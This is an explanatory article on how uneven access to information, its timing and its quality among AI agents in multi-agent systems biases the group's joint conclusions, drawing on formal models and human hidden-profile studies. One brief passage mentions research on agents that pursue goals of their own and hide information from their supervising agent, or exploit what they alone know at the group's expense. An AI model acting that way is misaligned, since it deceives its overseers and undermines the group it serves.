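# How unequal access to information shapes what groups of AI agents conclude

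## Agents, retrieval and three kinds of inequality

A multi-agent system is a group of AI programs that work on the same task and deliver one joint answer. Companies and researchers build such groups for web research, forecasting, medical questions, software and fact-checking, mostly because they hope several agents will find more, and catch more mistakes, than one. The agents seldom start with equal access to information. One may have a login to a database that the others cannot use, another may get its search results minutes earlier, and another may have landed on a bad web page. Researchers have studied how these differences affect the joint answer using mathematical models, groups of people and, more recently, language models. Most of the language-model experiments used models older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so their results may not hold for newer models.

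### Agents and retrieval

An *agent* is a language model that picks a tool such as web search, reads the result, and chooses its next step, continuing until it has an answer. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering account of Claude's Research feature, defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent's context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once, holds what it has read. Two agents running the same model can have different information because each has its own context.

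*Retrieval* means fetching documents or data from outside the model and adding them to that context. In retrieval-augmented generation, the simpler form, a program finds the passages most similar to the question and the model writes its answer from them. A research agent searches many times and changes its queries based on what it finds, so a small difference between two agents' early results can grow. Anthropic's system has a lead agent that splits up the question and starts three to five subagents in parallel. Each subagent searches with its own context and tools, then returns a summary of what it found.

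### From several answers to one

Agents can answer a question separately or through *multi-agent debate*, in which each agent states an answer, reads the others' reasons and may revise its answer over several rounds. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of the technique and found no agreed definition of it; only some researchers require the agents to reach consensus. In 72.2% of the 151 designs they catalogued, every agent's messages can reach every other agent. Only 6.0% let agents draw on outside documents or databases during the debate, so most of this literature concerns agents that have little information beyond the question and each other's messages.

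An *aggregation rule* turns the agents' final answers into one, the *collective conclusion*. Majority vote is the most common rule, used in 46.4% of the 97 designs for which Motger and colleagues could identify one. Others keep the agents talking until they all agree (20.6%), weight the votes (5.2%) or average numerical answers (4.1%). Of all 151 designs, 39.1% leave the final decision to a judge, a separate agent that reads the debate.

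Agents' answers are usually weighted by confidence, but language models tend to overstate theirs. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison in which votes weighted by corrected confidence scores did slightly better than votes weighted by raw scores or a plain majority. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, weight each forecast by how extreme it is instead of by a self-reported score. They reason that an agent with stronger private evidence will make a more extreme forecast. A forecast of probability p gets the weight |log(p/(1−p))|, so a forecast of 50% counts for nothing and one of 95% counts for a lot, and they then take the weighted average of the log-odds. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) offers a proof that weighting by confidence improves debate on average, assuming that more confident answers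 are more often right, which depends a good deal on what the agents have read.

### Access, speed and quality

*Access* concerns which sources an agent may open. Permissions are the most obvious cause of unequal access. For example, a company might give only one agent a login to the personnel files. Permissions can also limit what an agent may repeat. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), a set of simulated workplace conversations, gives each agent some facts it may tell everyone, some it may share only in a private message, and some it must keep to itself. An agent can therefore know the deciding fact but not be allowed to share it with the group.

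An agent's access to information also depends on its tools. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that searches the web for something that exists only in Slack, a workplace chat service, and is bound to fail. Agents may also search different indexes, which are catalogues of the pages a search service covers. A page missing from an agent's index is effectively as inaccessible to it as one behind a login. Context limits are a less obvious source of inequality. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that whatever a subagent has read becomes private to it, because the supervising agent sees only the subagent's report.

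*Speed* concerns when results arrive. A live database may take minutes to respond, while a stored web page takes a fraction of a second, and an agent that needs six searches finishes later than one that needs two. Anthropic's lead agents wait for every subagent in a batch, so one slow search can delay the whole system, but no results are lost. If a group instead works to a deadline, or settles as soon as most members agree, it leaves out any evidence that arrives later.

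*Quality* concerns how accurate and relevant the documents are. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of its agents consistently chose content farms, sites that produce pages to rank high in search results, over authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set of 500 questions with an average of 5.53 documents each, of which 1.70 are false or irrelevant. The researchers made the false documents by replacing the right answer in real pages with a plausible wrong one. In their debate method, each agent receives a single document, so one agent may argue from an accurate page and another from an altered one.

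Agents can disagree even when they all have good evidence. In one of their examples, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. An agent with a page about the basketball player answers 1963, an agent with a page about a professor of the same name answers 1956, and both are right.

### One team, one question

In an invented example, agents A, B and C run the same model and have to say whether a battery factory that closed after a fire will reopen by 1 June. Three documents are relevant. In a press release, the company promises that the factory will reopen. A local newspaper reports that the company has called its workers back. In an inspection report held in its register, the safety regulator refuses the operating permit, although the company can still appeal.

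Suppose the odds of reopening start out even and the documents are independent. The press release and the newspaper each double the odds, and the inspection report divides them by twenty. An agent that has read only the press release and the newspaper arrives at odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. An agent that has read all three documents arrives at 4 to 20, or 17%. If A, B and C all read everything, they all arrive at 17%, and the team's choice of aggregation rule makes no difference.

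If the register instead requires a login and only C has one, A and B say 80%, C says 17%, and the majority answer is yes. The average is 59%, and the extremity weights of Li, Tao and colleagues give 57%, so both also favour the wrong answer. The press release and the newspaper have been counted three times and the inspection report once. Discussion could correct this if C states what the report contains and A and B believe it, since all three would then say 17%. Hidden-profile tasks, in which the decisive facts start out scattered among the members, test whether groups manage this.

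In the speed case, every agent has the login that only C had before, but they get their results at different times. The register handles one search at a time, and each takes ten minutes. C is first in the queue, then B, then A. If the team collects its answers after fifteen minutes, only C has the report, and the figures are the same as in the access case. If the team waits for half an hour, every agent has the report and answers 17%, whereas waiting would not have helped an agent without a login.

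Finally, suppose everyone can search freely and at the same pace, but with different search tools. C's tool finds the inspection report. The tool that A and B use ranks higher a content farm page with the false claim that the inspectors have approved the factory. A and B believe the page, multiply their odds by five and get 20 to 1, or 95%. The average rises to 69% and the weighted forecast to 88%. Confidence weighting is the worse of the two numerical rules here because the most confident agents are the ones with the false page.

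| What is unequal | A | B | C | Majority | Average | Confidence-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 17% | 17% | No | 17% | 17% |
| Access | 80% | 80% | 17% | Yes | 59% | 57% |
| Speed, after 15 minutes | 80% | 80% | 17% | Yes | 59% | 57% |
| Speed, after 30 minutes | 17% | 17% | 17% | No | 17% | 17% |
| Quality | 95% | 95% | 17% | Yes | 69% | 88% |

### What counts as bias

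The 17% in this example is the team's *full-information benchmark*, which is how well a single agent does when it has all the evidence held across the group. The benchmark is an answer for a single question and an accuracy for a set of questions. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, measure it directly by giving an agent every fact and recording its choice before any discussion. They compare this with how a group of agents running the same model does after discussion when the facts are split among them. Across the 15 models they tested, from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, the benchmark ranged from 43.5% to 98.1%, so a group's score is hard to interpret without the benchmark for its own model.

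Comparisons of groups with single agents often measure the ability to find information together with the ability to use it. Anthropic reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. The single agent had to do its own searching. The result suggests that the team was better at finding and reporting information overall, but it doesn't show how well the team used what it found.

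An agent's influence is how much its contribution changes the collective conclusion. A better-informed agent should have more influence. In the access example, C has read everything that A and B have read, plus one more document, so the team should adopt C's conclusion, and the votes of A and B should add nothing. Giving each agent one vote produces the error, even though it looks fair.

A group is *biased* when its members' influence departs systematically from the weight of their evidence, and this moves the group's conclusion away from the full-information benchmark. Bias can also favour the agent with special access. Suppose that C has seen only an internal memo that halves the odds of reopening, while A and B have the press release and the newspaper. All the evidence together gives odds of 4 to 2, or a 67% probability of reopening. If A and B defer to C because its source is exclusive,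 C has too much influence and the team answers no.

A group can be wrong without being biased. If the factory wins its appeal and reopens in May, a team that considered all the evidence and gave reopening a 17% chance was unlucky. A single odd answer may also be due to chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. A fairer test for bias is to run the group many times, then redistribute the same documents among the agents and run it many times again. If the typical conclusion changes, the cause is which agents held which documents, because the total evidence stayed the same.

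When sources differ in quality, a benchmark agent that cannot tell good pages from bad will make a misled group look better than it is. In the last version of the example, a single agent given all the documents, including the false page, arrives at even odds if it trusts the content farm as much as the register. If it recognises that the register is the original source, its estimate returns to 17%.

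A, B and C all want the right answer and report truthfully, but the team still gets it wrong, so this failure doesn't require a dishonest agent. By contrast, Rauba and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that have goals of their own and hide things from their supervisor. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise defines a harm called information asymmetry exploitation, in which an agent uses what it alone knows to gain at the expense of the others or of the group.

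### Unequal information and unequal ability

Many experiments on mixed groups vary the models' ability but give them all the same information. In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen-7B agents and a stronger model debate hard mathematics problems that all three could see. Gemma-3-12B scored 9.1 points higher than Qwen-7B when each debated only with copies of itself. With Gemma as the third member, the Qwen agents gained 7.89 points more after one exchange than they did among themselves. With GPT-OSS-120B, which was 21.5 points ahead, they gained 16.92 more. In the five settings with all the necessary comparisons, the group's majority answer was never more accurate than the influential member at its best. Much of the benefit came from the strong model passing on its answers, which a user could have got by asking it directly.

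That shortcut fails when each agent holds a different part of the information, because no single member has enough to answer well. A stronger model in A's place would still lack the inspection report. Giving A the report would close the gap in the factory example, but would not help a model that cannot do the mathematics.

In practice, differences in model ability and access to information are hard to separate, since a more able model also writes better search queries and so finds better documents. Li, Tao and colleagues separate them by fixing the evidence in advance. They collected 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with up to 30 documents for each, and ran three agents on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini in the main experiments. They gave all three agents the same half of the documents as *shared evidence* and divided the other half among them as *private evidence*,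 with each document going to only one agent. The agents do not search for themselves, so at the start they differ only in the documents they have.

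## What formal models predict when evidence is spread unevenly

Formal models simplify further than Li, Tao and colleagues did. They replace each agent with a rule for forming an opinion, so if the group misses its full-information benchmark, the cause must be how the evidence is distributed or how the group combines it. Most of these models come from economics, political theory and applied mathematics, and were designed with people in mind. They show which errors are possible and under what conditions, but not how often groups of language models make them.

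### Three ways a vote misuses evidence

*Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2022) describes three ways a majority vote can misuse evidence the group already has. A fact that many voters know counts for too much, because it sways many votes. A voter with strong evidence gets the same single vote as a voter with weak evidence. Facts that are informative only in combination go unused if no voter holds all of them.

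These errors are easy to calculate in log-odds, the scale on which Li, Tao and colleagues average forecasts. With natural logarithms, 0 means 50%, +1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. If facts are independent once the true answer is fixed, their log-odds add up. In the examples below, options A and B start even, and a positive number favours A.

The first problem is that adding agents' log-odds can count shared evidence more than once. For example, three agents all know one fact worth +1.0 in log-odds for A, and each also holds a different private fact worth 0.6 for B. Each agent arrives at +0.4, or 60% for A, so they vote 3 to 0 for A. Adding their log-odds, which is meant to pool their evidence, gives +1.2, or 77% for A, because it counts the shared fact three times. Counting each of the four facts once gives 1.0 − 1.8 = −0.8, or 31% for A. This is a small example of a hidden profile, and the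 error grows with the group. With ten such agents, adding the log-odds gives 98% for A, while counting each fact once gives less than 1%.

The agents' final probabilities aren't enough to detect the problem, because three agents who each reached 60% from entirely separate evidence would justify the 77%. To distinguish the two situations, a rule for combining the probabilities also needs their *provenance*, a record of which source each claim came from and which agents hold it.

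If each agent instead has a single fact that nobody else has, worth +1, +1 and −3 in log-odds, two agents favour A at 73% and the third gives it only 5%. The vote is 2 to 1 for A, although the facts add up to −1, or 27% for A. Adding the log-odds gives the right answer here because no fact is counted twice. The vote gives the wrong answer because it weights all three agents equally, even though the third has much stronger evidence.

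Some facts are informative only in combination. Suppose a factory is waiting for parts that were sent on one of two trucks, and only one of the trucks arrived, with every combination equally likely. One agent knows that the parts were on the first truck, and another knows that the second truck arrived. Each agent alone gives the parts a 50% chance of having arrived, but the two facts together show that they did not. Adding the agents' log-odds still gives 50%, because both are zero.

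Dietrich and Spiekermann call facts complementary when their combined information differs from the sum of what each contains alone. Facts that are independent given the true answer cannot be complementary. The facts in the truck example are not independent in this way, so the arithmetic that worked for the other two examples does not work there. Dietrich and Spiekermann also describe voters who want to reject any candidate with extreme views. One voter has evidence that a candidate is far to the left and another has evidence that she is far to the right, so both would reject her. If both pieces of evidence are noisy, then taken together they most likely mean that she is a centrist.

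The table gives the probability of A. In the truck example, A means that the parts arrived. The confidence weights are the same as in the battery factory example.

| Evidence | Vote | Average | Confidence-weighted | Added log-odds | All evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared fact (+1.0), three private facts (−0.6 each) | A, 3 to 0 | 60% | 60% | 77% | 31% |
| Three separate facts (+1, +1, −3) | A, 2 to 1 | 50.3% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
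| Two trucks | Tie | 50% | Undefined, since all weights are zero | 50% | 0% |

No rule for combining final answers gets all three right. The agents have to tell each other what they know.

### When discussion makes a vote worse

Dietrich and Spiekermann then model discussion. Each source yields a number drawn from a bell curve, centred on +1 if A is right and on −1 if B is right. Each voter adds up the numbers from the sources it has found and votes for A if the total is positive and B if it is negative. They prove that this is the rational way to use such evidence. During discussion, a voter shares each of its sources with some probability, and each other voter absorbs a shared source with some probability.

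With five sources and a standard deviation of 2, even a voter who has every source picks the right option only 86.8% of the time. A group can do worse than this because no one found certain sources, which adding members can fix, or because voting makes poor use of sources that someone did find, which discussion can fix.

Adding members is a weak substitute for discussion. Without discussion, the theorem guarantees that a growing group will approach 86.8% only if each member has more than an 87% chance of finding each source. With discussion, a 20% chance is enough, provided that members absorb 85% of the sources that others share and newcomers keep sharing.

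They then simulated groups of nine, mostly with five sources, averaging the results of a million rounds for each setting. Discussion improved the vote when members shared much of what they had and every source was equally easy to pass on. It made the vote worse in some settings where one source was much easier to share or absorb than the others. It also made the vote worse when members shared each source only 10% of the time but readily absorbed whatever they heard, because the only fact anyone mentions may then be a misleading one that everyone absorbs.

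The remaining harmful case is more surprising because the group starts out so accurate. Each of nine members has one source that nobody else has. With the paper's settings, the vote before discussion is right about 89% of the time, close to the 93% that all nine sources would give. Partial sharing then makes the vote less accurate by giving a few sources extra weight. Nearly complete sharing helps, because everyone ends up with all the sources. Overcounting caused the harm in every harmful case that Dietrich and Spiekermann found. Discussion rarely increased the inequality between members, and it left more complementary facts unused only when it brought in new ones.

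Several of the formal models' assumptions are doubtful for language-model agents. One is that members find sources independently, but agents running the same model may write similar queries and find the same pages. Another is that members judge the strength of evidence correctly, but language models tend to overstate their confidence and can mistake a false page for a good one. The result on complementary facts also requires that no member loses a source during discussion, but an agent with a full context window may have to drop or shorten what it has read.

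### Why agents might keep evidence to themselves

In that model, chance determines whether evidence is shared. In *Deliberation and epistemic democracy*, Ding and Pivato (2021) instead give agents a reason to share or stay silent. All agents are honest and want the group to be right, but explaining a fact takes time and effort. So an agent speaks up only when it disagrees with the current majority, and it discloses only facts that support its own view. Each fact favours one of two options, all facts are equally reliable, and an agent sides with the option supported by more of the facts it knows, both private and public.

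*Deliberation as Evidence Disclosure* (Chingoma and Haret, 2023) uses similar assumptions and gives an example in which honest disclosure turns a correct majority vote into a wrong one. Three facts support option *a* and two support option *b*, so *a* is better. Agents 1 and 2 each hold one fact for *a*. Agent 3 holds the third fact for *a* and both facts for *b*. The first vote is 2 to 1 for *a*. Agent 3 disagrees and discloses both of its facts for *b*. Agents 1 and 2 now each know two facts for *b* and one for *a*, so they switch. Everyone now agrees on *b*, so no agent has a reason to disclose more, and the facts for *a* are never shared.

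The outcome changes if agents disclose one fact at a time, as in Ding and Pivato's serial procedure, because agents 1 and 2 can reply before agent 3 has revealed both of its facts for *b*. After agent 3 reveals the first, agents 1 and 2 are evenly torn and agent 3 still favours *b*, so *b* leads. Being torn counts as disagreeing with a majority for *b*, so one of them reveals its fact for *a*. That puts *a* back in the lead. Agent 3 then reveals its other fact for *b*, and someone answers with another fact for *a*. No facts for *b* are left to disclose, and the group settles on *a*.

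Ding and Pivato prove that the serial procedure always ends in the decision that full disclosure would produce, as long as no two agents hold the same fact and at least one agent's private facts are evenly balanced. If the public evidence favours one option at the start, at least one agent must also disagree with it. When all dissenting agents speak in the same round, the guarantee covers only groups with no more than four agents whose private evidence leans one way, and only if the public evidence starts out balanced. In larger groups, several disclosures at once can push the public evidence so far to one side that agents with contrary facts change their minds and never disclose those facts.

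A group can choose the wrong answer even when it has much more evidence for the right one. Chingoma and Haret show that if agents speak only for an option they think strictly better, *a* is certain to win under all the procedures they study only if it has at least *n* times as many facts as *b*, where *n* is the number of agents. In the three-agent example, *a* would need six facts to be certain of beating *b*'s two. This is the worst case, and *a* often won in their simulations with a smaller lead. It did worse when the facts for *a* were spread evenly and a few agents held most of the facts for *b*, as agent 3 does.

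The assumption that speaking takes effort doesn't fit language models, which produce text easily. Most debate procedures also make every agent speak in every round, whether it agrees or not, and a designer can tell each agent to list everything it has found. But speaking every round doesn't guarantee that an agent discloses every fact, since it could use its turn to agree with the others. The formal models also assume that everyone who hears a fact believes it and counts it correctly. Agent 3 would not have swayed the others if they had asked where its facts came from and found the evidence weak.

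### Averaging, and who gets listened to

In the DeGroot model, agents exchange estimates instead of facts. In each round, every agent replaces its estimate with a weighted average of its own estimate and those of the agents it hears from. If all agents can influence one another, directly or through intermediaries, and each gives some weight to its own estimate, the group converges on a single number.

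How much each agent contributes to the group's final estimate depends on who listens to it. Suppose a lead agent exchanges estimates with two others who don't hear each other, and in each round every agent takes a plain average of its own estimate and those it hears. If the starting estimates are L for the lead agent and X and Y for the others, then after one round the lead agent holds (L + X + Y)/3 and the others hold (X + L)/2 and (Y + L)/2. Multiplying the three agents' estimates by 3, 2 and 2 and adding them gives 3L + 2X + 2Y both before and after the round, so this sum never changes. When the agents finally agree, the sum is seven times their common estimate, which must therefore be (3L + 2X + 2Y)/7.

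The lead agent therefore has 43% of the influence, and the other two have 29% each. With nine agents around it instead of two, the lead agent has 36% and each of the others has 7%. In general, if agent *i* gives agent *j* the weight *a*<sub>ij</sub>, the agents' shares of influence *w* satisfy *w*<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub>*a*<sub>ij</sub>. An agent gains influence when influential agents give it weight, and the formula does not include the quality of its evidence.

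Which agent holds a fact can by itself decide the group's answer. The three facts from the earlier example, worth +1, +1 and −3, together give A a 27% chance. If the lead agent holds the strong fact for B, the group settles on 44% for A, but if X holds it, the group settles on 54% and chooses the wrong option. This matters for systems such as Anthropic's, in which subagents report to a lead agent, though a lead agent that reads the evidence in the reports can do better than one that only averages them.

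A second weakness of averaging is that the result cannot lie outside the range of the numbers averaged. In the overcounting example, all three agents start at 60%, so they stay there however long they talk and whatever the network looks like, and they never reach the correct figure of 31%. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each agent also keeps returning partway to its original estimate, has the same limit.

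### Do language models behave like averagers?

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) tests whether groups of language models stay within the range of their initial estimates. The researchers gave three copies of a model the same list of symptoms and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses, with probabilities. They then connected the agents in a ring for five more rounds. In each round, every agent saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's, including a short explanation, and revised its probabilities. The researchers ran ten cases three times on each of three models, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, for a total of 90 runs.

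In 77% of the Llama runs, some agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 10 percentage points above the highest initial estimate, which pure averaging would never produce. The same happened in 23% of runs with Qwen and 27% with gpt-oss.

Random variation could account for some of this, since a model may give a different probability each time it answers. Each run has three initial estimates and fifteen later ones. If all eighteen were random draws from the same distribution, the highest would be one of the later fifteen in 83% of runs. So it means little that each of the three models exceeded the initial range by more than 2 points in about 75% of runs. The gap between Llama and the others appears only at the 10-point threshold, which the researchers acknowledge they chose by hand.

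Their own explanation is that each agent has a hidden anchor, a fixed belief that keeps pulling its answers towards it whatever its neighbour says. They fitted this model to some runs of a case and used it to predict another run of the same case. For Llama, it explained 44% of the variation in how estimates changed from round to round, compared with about 5% for the two averaging models, DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen. For Qwen, it did no better on average than the averaging models, which explained about 10%. For gpt-oss, it did worse than predicting the average change, while the averaging models explained 12 to 13%. Averaging thus fails for Llama and describes the other two only weakly.

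The agents also read each other's explanations, so a good argument, rather than the anchor, could have raised an agent's confidence above anyone's starting point. Pokharel and Dantu inferred the anchors from the agents' answers and did not look for them inside the models. Moving outside the initial range didn't make the groups more accurate. Llama's final diagnosis was right in 43% of runs, against 57% for each of the others. Since every agent saw the same symptoms, the experiment didn't test whether a group can leave that range when its members hold different facts, which the overcounting example requires.

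### How a few early choices start a cascade

When agents answer one after another and see earlier agents' choices but not their evidence, they may start a *cascade*, in which later agents copy earlier ones instead of using their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that this can happen even if every agent reasons perfectly.

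Suppose A and B start out equally likely, and A is right. Each agent receives one private signal, which is correct with probability 0.7, and signals are independent given the true answer. An agent that finds the options equally likely flips a coin.

The first agent follows its signal, so it chooses B with probability 0.3. The second agent can infer the first agent's signal from this choice. If both signals favour B, it chooses B. If its own signal favours A, the two signals cancel and it flips a coin. The probability that both choose B is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. By the same reasoning, both choose A with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595. In the remaining 21% of cases they choose differently, and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

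Suppose the first two agents both chose B and the third agent's signal favours A. Two choices of B are 0.595/0.195, or about 3.1, times as likely if B is right as they are if A is right. The third agent's own signal is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely if A is right as it is if B is right. The earlier choices outweigh the signal, so the third agent also chooses B. It would have chosen B whatever its signal was, so the fourth agent learns nothing new from its choice. The fourth agent therefore faces the same odds and also chooses B, as does every agent after it.

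If a pair of agents doesn't start a cascade, the next pair faces the same odds. About 25% of cascades therefore end up wrong (0.195/(0.195 + 0.595)). A single agent using only its own signal would be wrong 30% of the time, so a long queue does only slightly better than one agent. If eleven agents had voted independently, the majority would have been wrong only 8% of the time.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, reached the same conclusion independently. In his example, 100 people choose between two restaurants, and their prior information gives restaurant A a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine have a private signal for B, but the one with a signal for A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so she chooses A because of its slight initial advantage, and everyone after her does too. If she had followed her own signal, the third person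 and everyone after would have chosen B. In his formal model, which has many options and some people without a signal, Banerjee finds that people might all do better if the first few could not see each other's choices.

Unequal information makes the order matter even more. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that if the best-informed agent goes first, everyone else copies it. For example, if the first agent's signal is 71% accurate and everyone else's is 70%, the second agent always defers, and the whole group is right 71% of the time. If the first agent's signal is only 69% accurate, the second agent follows its own signal. The third agent can then use three signals and is right 78% of the time. So it can help to have the best-informed agents speak last, because their signals are strong enough to overturn a cascade and the others have already shown some of what they know.

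A cascade is also easy to break, because it rests on only a few signals however many agents have joined it. A single public signal, even one slightly weaker than each agent's own, is enough to make the next agent use its own evidence again. In the paper's calculations with signals that are 75% accurate, 81% of agents in the thousandth position were in a correct cascade when no public information arrived, compared with 98% when an average of ten public signals arrived along the way.

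How well this theory applies to language models depends mostly on what the agents pass on to each other. The theory describes agents that see only earlier answers. In most debates, agents also read each other's reasons, and if those reasons contain the evidence, a run of contrary signals will eventually change the group's answer. Debating agents can usually revise their answers too, while agents in the theory choose only once. Language models also may not weigh earlier choices as Bayes' rule requires. They might copy more or less than the theory predicts, and finding out requires experiments. Copies of one model may also misread a document in the same way, so their signals would not be independent.

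### Why the first answers may be the most biased

In a cascade, agents answer in an order fixed in advance. In *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not* (Linn, Lawley and colleagues, 2024), each agent instead answers as soon as its belief reaches a threshold on either side. The belief, measured in log-odds, drifts towards the right answer as evidence comes in, but also moves up and down at random. Agents start with different biases, which may come from earlier information or only from assumptions, and they don't communicate.

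In a large group, the first agents to answer are almost always those that started closest to a decision threshold, and they choose the option they already favoured, whether or not it is right. They need only a short run of chance evidence to reach it, and with many such agents, one is almost certain to get that run early. In one simulation, half of 10,000 agents started neutral and half started halfway to the wrong answer. The first to answer was a biased agent that chose wrongly, and the last, which took about a thousand times as long, chose correctly.

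The researchers also calculated how quickly this effect grows with group size. If the most biased agents start at distance L<sub>0</sub> from a threshold, the chance that the first answer comes from an agent starting at a greater distance L shrinks roughly as N<sup>1−(L/L<sub>0</sub>)²</sup>, where N is the number of agents. In the simulation, the neutral agents start twice as far away as the biased ones, so the chance falls roughly as 1/N³. By contrast, the last agents to answer choose as if they had never been biased, which makes them right about 73% of the time with the simulation's settings.

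Linn and colleagues note from earlier work that in groups without any initial bias, the agents with the best evidence are both the fastest and the most accurate. A team that wants to give early answers less weight therefore needs some idea of why those answers came early.

The prediction is also least certain for small groups, because the proof concerns very large ones. In groups of about 100, the most biased agent is still nearly certain to answer first if the starting beliefs are far enough apart and the evidence isn't too strong. But many language-model teams have only a few agents. These agents may also finish early for reasons unrelated to confidence, such as a fast database or a limit on the number of searches. Copies of the same model probably start with much the same bias from training, so the differences between them would come mainly from the first documents they read.

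## What experiments with human groups found

Formal models show that a group can discuss a decision without anyone mentioning the decisive facts. Since 1985, psychologists have measured how often this happens in human groups by giving them hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts every member has at the start favor a wrong option.

### The student president experiment

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four university students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 facts, which other students had rated beforehand as positive, neutral or negative. Candidate A had eight positive facts, while B and C had four each. All three had four negative facts, so A was the best choice.

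In some groups, every member read the complete profiles. In the others, each member read ten facts about each candidate, eight that the whole group had and two that nobody else had. The researchers chose the private facts to hide A's strengths. The table gives the version in which they also hid B's weaknesses.

| Candidate | Complete profile | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 positive, 4 neutral, 4 negative | 2 positive, 4 neutral, 4 negative |
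| B | 4 positive, 8 neutral, 4 negative | 4 positive, 5 neutral, 1 negative |
| C | 4 positive, 8 neutral, 4 negative | 1 positive, 8 neutral, 1 negative |

B looked much better than A to each member, although the four together had all 48 facts. The researchers had warned the students that others might know things they didn't. The students had to hand back the profiles before the discussion, so they argued from memory.

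Of the 18 groups with complete profiles, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided facts. The full-information benchmark is 67%, the share of individual students who preferred A after reading complete profiles but before discussion. Discussion raised groups with complete profiles above that benchmark but didn't help groups with divided facts. In the version shown in the table, members' support for A fell from 25% before discussion to 20% after it, while support for B rose from 61% to 75%.

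Members' initial preferences largely determined what their group chose. Across the whole experiment, 25 groups began with three of the four members in agreement, and 24 of those groups chose the candidate those three preferred. Seven groups with divided facts chose A, but each had started with at least two members who preferred A.

Before and after the discussion, Stasser and Titus also asked the students to write down what they remembered. Students who had each been given only some of the facts remembered more of the winner's good points afterwards, even though most of them had already read those points. They did not remember significantly more of the winner's bad points, although those were the points they had the most to learn about from each other.

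### Why shared facts come up more often

Stasser and Titus attribute the result to *biased sampling*. A group rarely discusses everything its members know, so the facts it does discuss are a sample. A fact is more likely to come up if more people know it, because any of them might mention it. It is also more likely to come up if it supports what members already prefer, because they remember such facts more easily and feel expected to argue for their own candidate.

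A fact is more likely to come up in discussion when more members of the group know it. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p*, independently of the others, a fact that *n* people know comes up with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* = 0.3 and a group of four, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows.

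The formula, applied to the profiles in the table, shows how a discussion could mislead a group even if no member argued for a favourite. On average, the group would hear 3.0 of A's four negative facts but only 2.4 of its eight positive ones, and 3.0 of B's four positive facts but only 1.2 of its four negative ones. B would look better than A, as it did before anyone spoke.

The gap between shared and private facts nearly disappears when people mention almost everything they know. With *p* = 0.9, a private fact comes up 90% of the time and a shared one practically always. Adding members makes only shared facts more likely to come up. With *p* = 0.3, going from three people to eight raises the chance for a shared fact from 66% to 94%, while the chance for a private fact stays at 30%.

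Real discussions show the same bias, but less strongly than the formula predicts. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) filmed groups of three choosing a pilot for an airline. The groups mentioned 79% of the shared facts and 55% of the private ones. If *p* is 0.55, the formula gives 91% for shared facts. This difference may be because group members tend to remember and forget the same facts, so a second or third holder adds less than the formula assumes.

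Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of the discussion on shared facts, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected how good their decisions were.

### How general the failure is

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group decision-making task*, a later experiment with the same kind of task, reports their finding that groups with divided facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had every fact. A group that succeeds 83% of the time with full information would succeed about 10% of the time with divided facts if "eight times" refers to probabilities,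 or about 38% if it refers to odds. Stasser and Titus's 18% lies in between. The heart-rate paper also reports that larger groups tend to discuss a greater proportion of their shared information but not necessarily more of their private information, as the sampling formula predicts.

*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008) gave all group members the same preferences over the options' features and added financial incentives. The groups still chose the inferior option most of the time, so differing tastes and a lack of motivation don't explain the failure.

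*Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality* studied executives whose information was unequal because they had searched for it themselves, as research agents do, and not because a researcher had divided it up. They mentioned facts known to everyone most often and facts known to only one person least often. The executives whose information overlapped most with their colleagues' also had the most influence, which is a problem for a group when only one member knows the deciding fact.

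### Facts that count before anyone speaks

A private fact can have too little influence even when sampling is not the problem. Gigone and Hastie (1993), in *The Common Knowledge Effect*, tested whether a fact's influence on a group's judgement depends directly on how many members knew it before they met. Groups of three read short descriptions of students and estimated the students' grades, first individually and then together.

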